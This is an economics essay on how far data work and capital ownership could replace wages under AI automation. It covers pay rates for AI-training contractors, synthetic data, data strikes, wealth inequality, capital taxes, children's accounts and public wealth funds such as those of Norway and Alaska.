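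Pay for AI training varies widely by task and platform. Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives Mercor's own average as $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found in early December 2026 that Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour for legal, medical and financial work open to Americans, while Volga Partners advertised $24.

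Workers often earn less than the advertised rate because training and meetings are unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in Portugal estimated their actual pay on the platform Outlier at around $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States estimated theirs at under $5.

The market supports fewer livelihoods than its size suggests. Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. At $111 an hour, that buys about 250,000 hours a week, or about 6,300 full-time jobs. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network has more than five million experts who get paid to train AI. If they shared the $4 million equally, each would get less than $300 a year. If all the suppliers in the table pass on two thirds of their revenue to workers,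 as Mercor roughly does, and workers average $31 an hour, the group supports about 70,000 full-time jobs.

### Is expertise getting scarcer?

Foody argues that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models improve, because every job will need reliable AI systems and each company has its own procedures and standards. He claims that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, Dagens PS reports. His argument has some merit, because once a model makes few obvious mistakes, its developer needs people who can spot the subtle ones, and few people can.

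But the same process shrinks the pool of people whose help is worth paying for. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators while planning to hire many more specialists, according to Business Insider. Demand for specialists may not last either. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge, told Fast Company that he devises problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour, Dagens PS reports.

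Mercor seems to expect to spend a smaller share of its revenue on people. 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that Mercor's gross margin was 33 per cent in the second quarter and that the company expects 56 per cent by 2030. Direct costs, which are mainly contractors' pay, would fall from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue. Contractors could still earn more in total if revenue grew by more than about half, and a shift towards selling software could explain part of the forecast. Even so, the forecast suggests that Mercor doesn't expect its experts to become much more expensive soon.

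There are also few buyers. About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large models on which most AI products run. After Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, several of Scale's other customers stopped working with it, and Scale has since cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI laboratories, according to Livemint. Individual workers have even less security. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a writer who had lost her previous work to AI. Mercor hired her to write ideal chatbot answers, paused the project two days after she started, and then cancelled it.

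### What authors and publishers receive

Published work is useful to AI developers, but how much its authors earn from it depends mostly on what the law lets developers use without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over roughly 480,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 a book before legal fees, and many authors have to share it with their publishers.

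The settlement was about piracy. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on books was fair use, meaning copyright law allows it without permission. If other courts agree, a developer can buy a second-hand copy, scan it and owe the author nothing.

Some developers have paid for licences anyway. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to an AI company, and kept the same amount for itself. An author would need to license 24 books a year on those terms to make $60,000. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit keeps that money, but an equal split among its roughly 73 million daily users at the time would have given each about 82 cents a year.

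### How well the substitutes work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers might use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since found several ways to get more out of the text they already have, which could limit how much bargaining power writers gain as unused text runs out.

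One alternative to human data is synthetic data, which AI systems produce. It had a bad reputation after Shumailov and colleagues (2024) published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model on human text, a second on the first one's output, and so on. Rare information disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. But in most of these experiments, each model's output replaced the human text, which developers have no reason to discard.

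Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the human data and added the synthetic data to it. The collapse didn't happen in their experiments with small language models, or with models that generate images and molecules. They also worked out the mathematics for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. If E is its error after training on the original data, the error after n rounds is

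nE if each round replaces the data, and E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if each round adds to it

After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large in the first case but only 1.55 times as large in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 times however many rounds follow.

Adding synthetic data can also help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 1,000 language models, found that mixing one part AI-rephrased text with two parts ordinary web text could reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone when there was a lot of data. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that, in a simplified setting, even a small fixed fraction of flawed synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. So developers still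 need human text and have to filter what they add to it, but they can do more with the human text they already own.

AI systems can also do some of the grading. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one summarising model on human ratings and another on ratings from an AI system. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of an earlier version 73 per cent of the time, and the second model's 71 per cent of the time. The AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. An AI grader may repeat the mistakes of the people who trained it, or favour writing like its own, so developers still use people to check it.

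A third approach grades answers with automatic checks rather than opinion. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs, so a model can attempt such tasks millions of times and learn from the results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero this way, without human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. However, it had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added some readable examples when it trained the next version.

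Most work has no such test. As 凤凰网 explains, nobody can run a program to check whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed grading criteria. This work takes few people. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria. An AI system applies them, so OpenAI can grade any number of answers without paying the doctors again.

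Some developers hope to need even less human grading. Mercor has bought Deeptune, which builds simulated office software for AI systems to practise in. 智东西 reports that some researchers expect such practice to replace human feedback in certain cases.

The hardest information to replace is about particular people and recent changes, such as what a patient felt this morning or which new rule a bank has adopted. Being hard to replace does not guarantee that this information will sell for enough to live on.

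### Why useful data can be cheap

Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A doctor who grades scans for ten hospitals has to do the work ten times, but if she writes one set of grading criteria, all ten can use it. Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that society gains when many firms use the same data, and that firms which own data may hoard it to keep rivals out. If people owned their data instead, they could sell it to several firms while protecting what they most wanted to keep private.

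This is the best economic argument for letting people own data about themselves, because they could sell the same information many times. But they can do that only if the first buyer can't pass the data on. In paid data work, the contract usually gives the client the rights to everything the worker produces. Rivals may not need the original data, since they can train their own models on answers from the first buyer's model. The doctor could therefore earn only a few hours' pay for criteria that are worth far more to the industry.

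One person's data can also reveal information about another, which leads to the race to the bottom that data unions are meant to prevent. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) analyses this problem. In a simplified version of its argument, two people would each need $100 to make up for a platform learning everything about them. They are so alike that data about one reveals 81 per cent of what the platform wants to know about the other. If each expects the other to sell, each expects to lose $81 worth of privacy either way, and so will sell her own data for $19.

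The platform then pays $38 for the data, even though the two of them value the privacy they lose at $200. If the data are worth $50 per person to the platform, it makes a profit of $62, but the trade destroys $100 of value overall. The low price here doesn't show that people care little about their privacy or that the data are nearly worthless to the buyer.

One person's data would be hard to value even without privacy concerns. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed using the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each person's share is the average of what their data add when people contribute data one at a time, taken over every possible order.

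Suppose Ana and Ben have identical records. One copy is worth $60 to a firm, and a second adds nothing. Chen has different records, which add $40 whether or not the firm has the others.

| Order in which people join | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chen adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chen | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ana, Chen, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ben, Ana, Chen | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Ben, Chen, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
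| Chen, Ana, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Chen, Ben, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Average | $30 | $30 | $40 |

A Shapley payment gives Ana $30, Ben $30 and Chen $40, which adds up to the full $100. But if the firm bargains with each of them separately, it can tell Ana that it already has Ben's records, and tell Ben that it already has Ana's. It pays each of them nothing and owes Chen at most $40. The method therefore describes what a fair division might look like, and gives the firm no reason to accept it. (Calculating it exactly for many people would also mean retraining the model an impossible number of times, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate it from a sample of orders.)

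### What happens when people withhold data

Ana and Ben would do better if they refused to sell separately. Researchers call such a refusal a data strike when many people take part. *"Data Strikes"* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film-recommendation service. The researchers removed some users' ratings from a public dataset, retrained the system, and measured how well it served everybody else. They tested strikes of different sizes and strikes by people with something in common, such as a taste for one genre. They concluded that data strikes could be effective and could add to the pressure from an ordinary boycott.

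*Data Leverage* (2021), a later framework by Vincent, Hecht and colleagues, distinguishes withholding data, deliberately corrupting it, and giving it to a competitor. Giving it to a competitor may be the most promising option for small groups. In another set of simulations, Vincent and Hecht (2021) found that if 20 per cent of users gave their data to a small competitor, the competitor could in some cases get 80 per cent of the way to the large firm's best performance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more competition, but it also suggests that a large firm might keep most of its performance with four fifths of its users on strike.

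The same difficulty appears with language models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and 1.69 is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion tokens, the same size as the paper's own model.

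| Share of text withheld | Rise in avoidable error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 60% |

A strike by 1 per cent of writers would be almost impossible to notice. If half of them joined, the developer could make up for the missing text by training a model about five times as large, using about two and a half times as much computing power. That would be expensive, but the developer might prefer it to paying half the writers in the world. The formula assumes that any text can replace any other, so a small group could have more power if its members wrote nearly everything on a rare disease. It also assumes, in the strikers' favour, that they can withdraw text the developer has already collected.

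The clearest real cases of withholding data since 2025 involve organisations. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI companies' crawlers by default for new customers and began testing a way for sites to charge them. Default blocking makes withholding much easier because website owners don't have to coordinate a strike. But it works only against crawlers that Cloudflare can identify, and it doesn't affect text that developers already have.

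After striking for nearly a year, American video-game performers won a contract in 2025 that requires consent for digital copies of their voices and movements, and lets them suspend that consent during a future strike. They won it by refusing to perform while game companies still needed performers. The same year, more than 200 contractors who rated Google's AI answers lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions, according to Wired.

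### A ceiling on what data could pay

Even if a union won all its demands, it could not distribute more than AI companies earn. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI was taking in almost $70 billion a year. Shared equally among a reported 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be about $58 each per year. The revenue figure is uncertain because Axios relied on unnamed sources and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. In August, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion, or about $33 each.

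Paying each user $58 would also leave nothing for chips, electricity, staff or investors. If a tenth of revenue went to users, each would get less than $6 a year. People could collect from several developers, but OpenAI alone would need revenue of $6 trillion to pay each of its users $5,000, the amount Lanier and Weyl have suggested.

AI companies could pay more for data if AI takes over more of the economy. If they one day took in $50 trillion a year and spent a tenth of it on data, everyone on earth could receive about $600 a year. That would be life-changing for the very poorest, but it would not replace a wage in a rich country. Paying only a few experts would give each of them much more, but nearly everybody else would get nothing.

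### What to measure

The most useful number would be spending on human data per unit of computing power used in training. If a developer spends $100 million on human data for one model and $200 million for the next, which takes ten times as much computing power, that ratio falls by 80 per cent even though its data workers earn twice as much in total. A falling ratio would suggest that developers are finding substitutes, while total pay would show whether people could live on the work. Developers don't publish either number.

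The available evidence is ambiguous. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at about 3.4 times its 2025 level. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has continued, the ratio of Mercor's revenue to computing power would be falling slowly. But one company's growth is weak evidence about the whole market, especially when some of its customers may have switched from Scale.

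A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, one with fresh human judgements and one without, and repeating the comparison for each new generation. If the performance gap between the copies stayed the same or grew, that would support Foody's view. It would also help to know how long a set of expert criteria stays useful, which is close to the decay rate Ansari and colleagues had to assume.

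Outsiders can watch who buys human data. 智东西 reports that Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies outside AI than from foundation-model makers by 2028. If hospitals and banks keep paying for new judgements, changing standards probably do create lasting work. If they pay once for a set of criteria and then let an AI system maintain it, people will have sold something valuable that they can't sell again.

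## Can most people own enough capital to matter?

Unlike most data, capital can keep producing income for its owner, but only people who own enough of it can live on the returns. At a 4 per cent return, an income of $60,000 a year requires $1.5 million, about seven times what the typical American family owns.

### Who owns what now

The best evidence on American wealth comes from a survey that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs every three years. In the 2025 edition, published in October 2026, median net worth (what a family owns minus what it owes) was $215,900, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. That is 2 per cent more than in 2022 after inflation. Even if a family with that net worth could sell its home and invest everything at a 4 per cent return, it would earn about $8,600 a year.

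The mean is much higher, at $1.24 million. If American families divided their wealth equally, each could draw about $50,000 a year at 4 per cent. So the country already has nearly enough capital for everyone to live on, at least on paper, but most families own very little of it. (Much of the total is housing, which saves its owner rent but doesn't pay for groceries.)

The poorest families have almost nothing to invest. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), an article on a little-known website that quotes the Fed's survey tables, reports that the median net worth of the poorest quarter fell from $3,800 to $1,700. Young families, who have the most working years to lose, also became poorer. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports that median wealth fell 23 per cent to $33,000 among families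 headed by someone under 35, compared with a median of $504,000 among those headed by someone 75 or older.

In the 2022 survey that Trammell's essay uses, 42 per cent of families owned no shares, even through a fund or a retirement account. By 2025 that figure had risen to 44 per cent. The median holding among families who did own shares was $77,400, enough to yield about $3,100 a year at 4 per cent. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19 per cent owned shares directly.

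The Federal Reserve also estimates every quarter how much each group of households owns. The wealth column below comes from *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The column for shares combines Beren's figure for the richest 1 per cent with figures from Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) and *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), a page in the official database FRED. The dates differ slightly, and the two middle figures come from subtraction.

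| Households | Share of wealth, mid-2026 | Share of stocks and funds, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 36% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 12% |
| Poorest half | 2.3% | 1% |

The richest 1 per cent are about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each, according to CT Mirror (2026). The poorest half hold $3.4 trillion in financial assets, which include bank deposits and pensions as well as shares, according to FRED's *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). That is roughly $49,000 per household before debts, which would yield a little under $2,000 a year at 4 per cent.

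Beren calls the top group's 32.5 per cent share the highest since the series began in 1989, but the Federal Reserve's report on the 2025 survey says that wealth inequality has changed little. The two may differ because many of the quarterly figures are estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that statisticians fill in the quarters between surveys and forecast those after the latest one. The mid-2026 figures are probably based on the 2022 survey, so 32.5 per cent may no longer be a record once they are revised. The broad picture would stay the same, because no plausible revision would show the poorest half owning a large part of the stock market.

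### Measuring the gap

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient:

Gini = average gap between two randomly chosen people / (2 × average wealth)

The Gini coefficient of wealth is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large population owns everything. Suppose four people own $0, $0, $1,000 and $3,000. Their average wealth is $1,000. If we draw one person at random and then draw again from the same four, the average gap in wealth between the two draws is $1,250. The Gini coefficient is this gap divided by twice the average wealth, which is 0.625.

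Trammell puts the Gini coefficient for the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is probably too low. The household shares in the table give 0.75 if everyone within each group is equally rich, but wealth within the richest 1 per cent ranges from $12 million to billions, so the true figure must be higher. Trammell originally cited 0.83 from a report by the bank UBS and replaced it when the report disappeared from the web, but the old figure may have been closer.

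For shares he calculates 0.9 by the same method, using figures from 2023, and thinks the true value is well above that. The newer figures in the table give at least 0.87. (In a footnote he says that his calculation doesn't set a minimum. It does, because averaging within groups never raises a Gini.)

If wages vanished and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth is now. For comparison, the highest national Gini for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell expects inequality to be worse than today's wealth inequality, because poorer people's wealth is largely their homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips or robots, and he doubts that the very rich will want to buy it. This is a good point about who will gain from automation, though a family that owns its home outright needs less income than one that rents.

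### Why the gap could widen

A fortune grows at its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of the return that its owner saves. If two people earn 8 per cent, and one saves three quarters of it while the other saves half, their fortunes grow at 6 and 4 per cent. Suppose the first person starts with ten times as much. After 50 years she has 26 times as much:

10 × (1.06/1.04)^50 ≈ 26

The same difference in saving matters more when returns are higher.

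| Return on capital | Growth if the owner saves 75% | Growth if the owner saves 50% | A tenfold gap after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 4% | 26-fold |
| 12% | 9% | 6% | 40-fold |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 92-fold |

Both people get richer in every row. Even at 4 per cent growth, the smaller fortune multiplies sevenfold in 50 years. This growth leaves behind only people who have no capital.

Rich people also tend to get better returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and argued that large funds can afford better managers and have more investments to choose from. Trammell expects the gap in returns to persist mainly because small investors can't buy into most private companies.

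He attributes the growth of private companies to the kinds of assets companies own. Outsiders can count a factory's machines, but they find it hard to judge promising software, and a company that published the details would help its competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company privately. Small investors can't, so they offer less for its shares. Wealth concentration could add to the growth of private companies. A company goes public partly to raise money from many people, and it has less reason to do so if most people have little to invest.

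*Household Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) estimates how much this exclusion has mattered. Between 1979 and 2015, the share of American wealth belonging to the richest 1 per cent rose by about 13 percentage points. In a model where only wealthy people can invest in private innovation, it rises by about 9 points. The increase shrinks to 4 points if private companies stay as important as they were in 1979, and to less than 1 in a standard model where everyone earns the same return. These simulations suggest that unequal access to good investments could matter more than differences in how much people save, though another mechanism might fit the same facts.

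Today, founders with good ideas disrupt old fortunes by taking a large part of a company's value away from established investors. Trammell points out that this would stop if AI systems became the entrepreneurs, because the systems' owners would own the new companies too. Young people would also lose their usual way of catching up with their parents, saving from their pay, and inheritance would then decide most people's economic position.

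### How fast automation would have to be

Standard economic models disagree about how badly people without capital would do. In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's *Uneven Growth* (2021), automation raises the return on wealth because households supply the extra capital only if it pays them more. Owners of capital collect part of the gain from automation, while wages at the bottom can stagnate. Higher returns also make large fortunes grow faster, so inequality can rise long before machines do all the work.

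Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, get a more hopeful result for workers, although machines in their model eventually take over nearly every task. Each year machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. The remaining human tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, so workers can keep a stable share of income. Capital ends up with all the income only if

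θ > (1 − σ)(A − δ − ρ)

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, A is what a unit of capital would produce each year with no workers, δ is how fast capital wears out, and ρ is people's impatience. Using American data from 1970 to 2019 and setting σ at 0.5, they infer that θ, the pace of automation, was about 0.9 per cent a year. They put A − δ − ρ at 4.8 per cent or more, so θ would have to reach at least 2.4 per cent a year, nearly three times its past level.

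The data end before modern language models arrived, so the result is weak evidence about the pace to come. A tripling would be a big change, but a conceivable one for a technology meant to do most kinds of office work. The condition is still useful because it shows when owning capital becomes urgent. Below the threshold, workers in the model end up owning no capital, yet their consumption grows as fast as owners' consumption. Above it, they have to invest, and they earn lower returns than owners do. Bond and Kremens cite estimates that put the difference in returns at 1 to 3 percentage points. With a difference of 2 points and their preferred value for another parameter, workers' consumption grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than owners' consumption. At that rate, a worker who started at half of an owner's consumption would be at about 30 per cent after 50 years.

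### Does inequality matter if everyone is rich?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks that Trammell and Patel are worrying about the wrong thing. If machines can replace all human labour, he sees no reason to assume that people will still own the machines or that anyone will respect their property. But even if people do keep their property, as Trammell and Patel assume, he asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy, and says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing even if other people owned galaxies.

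He adds that a very small tax could keep everybody comfortable in such a rich world, and some simple arithmetic supports him. Paying $60,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $20 trillion, roughly two thirds of current US GDP. If the economy were ten times as large and prices had not risen, the same payments would cost less than 7 per cent of GDP.

Someone still has to levy the tax, though, and Mowshowitz accepts that great wealth can buy political power. He also says that people with no capital and no leverage would depend on charity, even if it came from the government. His argument is a good reason to worry less about how many times richer the owners are than everyone else, but it offers people no way to make the owners pay.

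### Taxing capital

Trammell proposes the same remedy as Piketty, a steep tax on large fortunes. He thinks democracies would find it easier to justify than today's taxes, since nobody would have to be rewarded for working hard. Its main drawback is that people would save less, and in an automated economy less saving means slower growth.

Suppose that, in Bond and Kremens's model, automation has passed their threshold, all income goes to capital, and the government wants workers to receive a fifth of national income. By their estimates, a yearly tax of 2.2 per cent on all capital would achieve this, but growth would fall from 2.4 to 1.3 per cent a year. If the government instead slowed automation until workers earned a fifth of national income from their jobs, growth would fall further, to 0.4 per cent.

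Owners can avoid the tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its taxes, she can put all her returns into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, it takes her more than eight years to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, an extreme rate Trammell also considers, it takes about seven months. A shortage of skilled workers limits today's tax havens, but factories run by robots could move there anyway. Trammell concludes that a capital tax needs international agreement, which may be harder to get because a country that stayed out could outgrow all the others.

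Mowshowitz is more optimistic about enforcement on Earth, where powerful governments can impose capital controls and pressure smaller ones. He is much more hostile to wealth taxes now. His rule of thumb is that most rich people will put up with high taxes on income and realised gains if a place has enough to offer, but will leave if it taxes wealth itself.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems but do less about inequality:

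- A tax on land and other natural resources can't drive them abroad. But it can't raise more than they earn, which is still only a small part of world income.
- A flat tax on spending, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, wouldn't discourage saving in the simplest model of an automated economy. It would raise poorer people's incomes, but the biggest savers would still end up with nearly all the capital.
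- A tax on large inheritances probably discourages saving less than a tax on the living, since about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. It would raise little if the rich stopped dying, as Mowshowitz expects.
- A rule that the rich must spend a minimum each year would stop their fortunes from growing so fast. Mowshowitz objects that it would cause enormous waste.

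*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2024) models a country where workers vote on a capital tax that funds a basic income. They want a high tax in the long run but a lower one during the transition, presumably because the economy is still building the machines whose output will fund the income later. But workers may have less political power by the time they want the higher tax.

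### Giving people accounts of their own

A government can also give people capital directly. An American law passed in 2025 does this on a small scale through children's accounts invested in funds of American shares. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. If the shares return 5 per cent a year after inflation, an account with only the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, while one to which the family adds the full $5,000 every year grows to about $143,000. The accounts therefore do most for children whose parents already have money to save.

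How much capital a child would need depends heavily on the return. The table shows the deposit at birth that would let someone draw $60,000 a year from age 18 without spending the capital.

| Yearly return after inflation | Capital needed at 18 | Deposit needed at birth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.2 million | $499,000 |
| 10% | $600,000 | $108,000 |
| 25% | $240,000 | $4,300 |

No government could afford this for every child at ordinary returns, but a few thousand dollars per child would be enough at 25 per cent, which is within the range Trammell considers likely under full automation. This is the most encouraging result for individual accounts, but it relies on 18 years of high returns before the owner needs any income, and a driver who loses his job at 50 cannot wait that long.

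People could also spend the capital itself, or sell it in a bad year. Trammell suggests the state might have to cap how fast people draw down their assets, as it already stops them from collecting a public pension early. He would also let banks invest small deposits more freely, so that ordinary savers could share in the returns big investors get.

### Public wealth funds

People cannot squander their share of the capital in a public wealth fund. Several politicians and one AI company put forward versions of this idea in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent levy that AI companies would pay in stock. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, and press reports have mentioned a stake of 5 per cent. Governor Gavin Newsom of California backed an equity fund, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed one for Britain that would pay a dividend. In February 2025, Donald Trump had ordered officials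 to plan a national fund. That August, the federal government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, although owning the stake does not in itself pay citizens anything.

These ideas would pay people very different amounts. A fund that owned half of a group of companies worth $14 trillion would hold $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would receive about $820 annually. A fund that owned 5 per cent of a single company worth $1 trillion would hold about $147 per person and, at the same rate, pay each about $6 a year.

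Even the $7 trillion fund couldn't replace wages. A fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $170 trillion to give every American $20,000 annually. CT Mirror's figures imply that all American households own about $175 trillion.

The larger fund would still change who owns the country's capital. Suppose the $7 trillion comes from household shareholders in proportion to what they own now, and every household gets an equal claim on the fund.

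| Households | Value given up | Value of their claim on the fund | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | $6.1 trillion | $0.7 trillion | −$5.4 trillion |
| Next 40% | $0.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion | +$2.0 trillion |
| Poorest half | $0.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion | +$3.4 trillion |

The poorest half would roughly double its financial assets. This calculation leaves out foreign shareholders, and early investors and staff own much of the private AI companies, so the richest tenth would probably bear even more of the cost.

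The best argument for such a fund is that it would insure people against losing their jobs to AI. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund will be worth little, but people will still have their jobs. If AI takes over most work, the fund's shares should become far more valuable. A tenfold rise would give each person a claim worth $206,000 and about $8,200 a year, or $33,000 a year for a family of four. This insurance works only if the profits go to the companies whose shares the fund owns, so a broad fund would be safer than one that held only AI developers.

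Opponents of a stock levy can reasonably say that it would discourage investment. Taking half of an existing company doesn't undo the investment that built it, but future founders will expect the same treatment and may start their companies in another country. A small voluntary stake avoids that problem but raises very little money. Either way, a government that relies partly on AI profits has a reason to protect them, which conflicts with its job of regulating the same companies and keeping their prices down.

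A government could instead borrow money and buy shares at the market price. Nobody would lose property, but citizens would gain only the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt, which could be negative in a bad decade. If the shares return 7 per cent and the government pays 4 per cent interest, a $7 trillion fund earns $210 billion a year after interest, or about $620 per person.

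### What Norway and Alaska pay

Norway and Alaska have the best-known public funds. Norway's was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $360,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. Under its spending rule, the government aims to use about 3 per cent of the fund a year, close to $11,000 per person. That money goes into the national budget to pay for services such as hospitals and pensions, so Norwegians don't receive cheques from the fund.

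Alaska's fund held about $85 billion in 2025, or about $115,000 per resident. The state draws up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, about $5,000 per resident. But it spends most of this on public services, and the cash dividend in 2025 was $1,000. The size of a fund is a poor guide to what people get from it, because politicians decide how to divide the proceeds.

Both funds also saved revenue from oil that belonged largely to the state, so they didn't require taking anyone's shares. An AI fund would lack that advantage. Norway has also had three decades of returns since its first deposit in 1996. To match Norway's fund per person, the United States would need more than $120 trillion, over two thirds of everything its households own.

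Most countries have neither large oil revenues nor large AI companies. If a $7 trillion fund belonged to all eight billion people on Earth, each would own $875 and receive $35 a year. Poor countries have narrowed the gap with rich ones in recent decades largely by using imported equipment to make their low-wage workers more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can do the work, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. An American levy on American companies might make a family in Ohio reasonably secure, but a family in Malawi would get nothing unless Americans chose to share the money.

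## Do owners keep control of their wealth, and do their rights last?

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote on who runs it. Most small shareholders ignore the vote, which does them little harm while they also have a salary. Control over what they own would matter much more to people who lived entirely on capital, as would protection against a government or company taking it.

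### Owning a company without running it

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined who could choose the directors of the 200 largest American non-financial companies. In 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough stock to choose the directors, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. AT&T had over half a million shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1 per cent.

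Small shareholders put up with this because resisting would cost them more than they would gain. Suppose replacing a bad chief executive would add $10 million to a company's value and a campaign to do it costs $50,000. Someone who owns 0.01 per cent of the company would gain $1,000 and won't bother, while someone who owns 5 per cent would gain $500,000.

Large shareholders sometimes get their way. In 2025 the investors in Core Scientific, a data-centre company, voted down a takeover by the AI cloud firm CoreWeave after a fund with 6.2 per cent of the shares opposed it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026).

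Founders can also prevent such revolts by giving their own shares extra votes. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company and each of her shares has k votes, her share of the votes is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, she has a majority of the votes once she owns just over 9 per cent of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta with about 13 per cent of the shares. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint the whole board. Other investors in such companies can't replace the management, even if they all think it is doing badly.

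Shareholders have nevertheless earned good returns in the nine decades since Berle and Means wrote. So people can live on capital they don't control, at least while courts enforce managers' duties and a few large investors monitor the managers.

### Who votes the shares in an index fund

People who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager, a practice called proxy voting. The three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control around 20 per cent of the average S&P 500 company, according to *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* (Goswami, 2025). The Harvard Law School Forum's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) puts the figure at 15 to 16 per cent.

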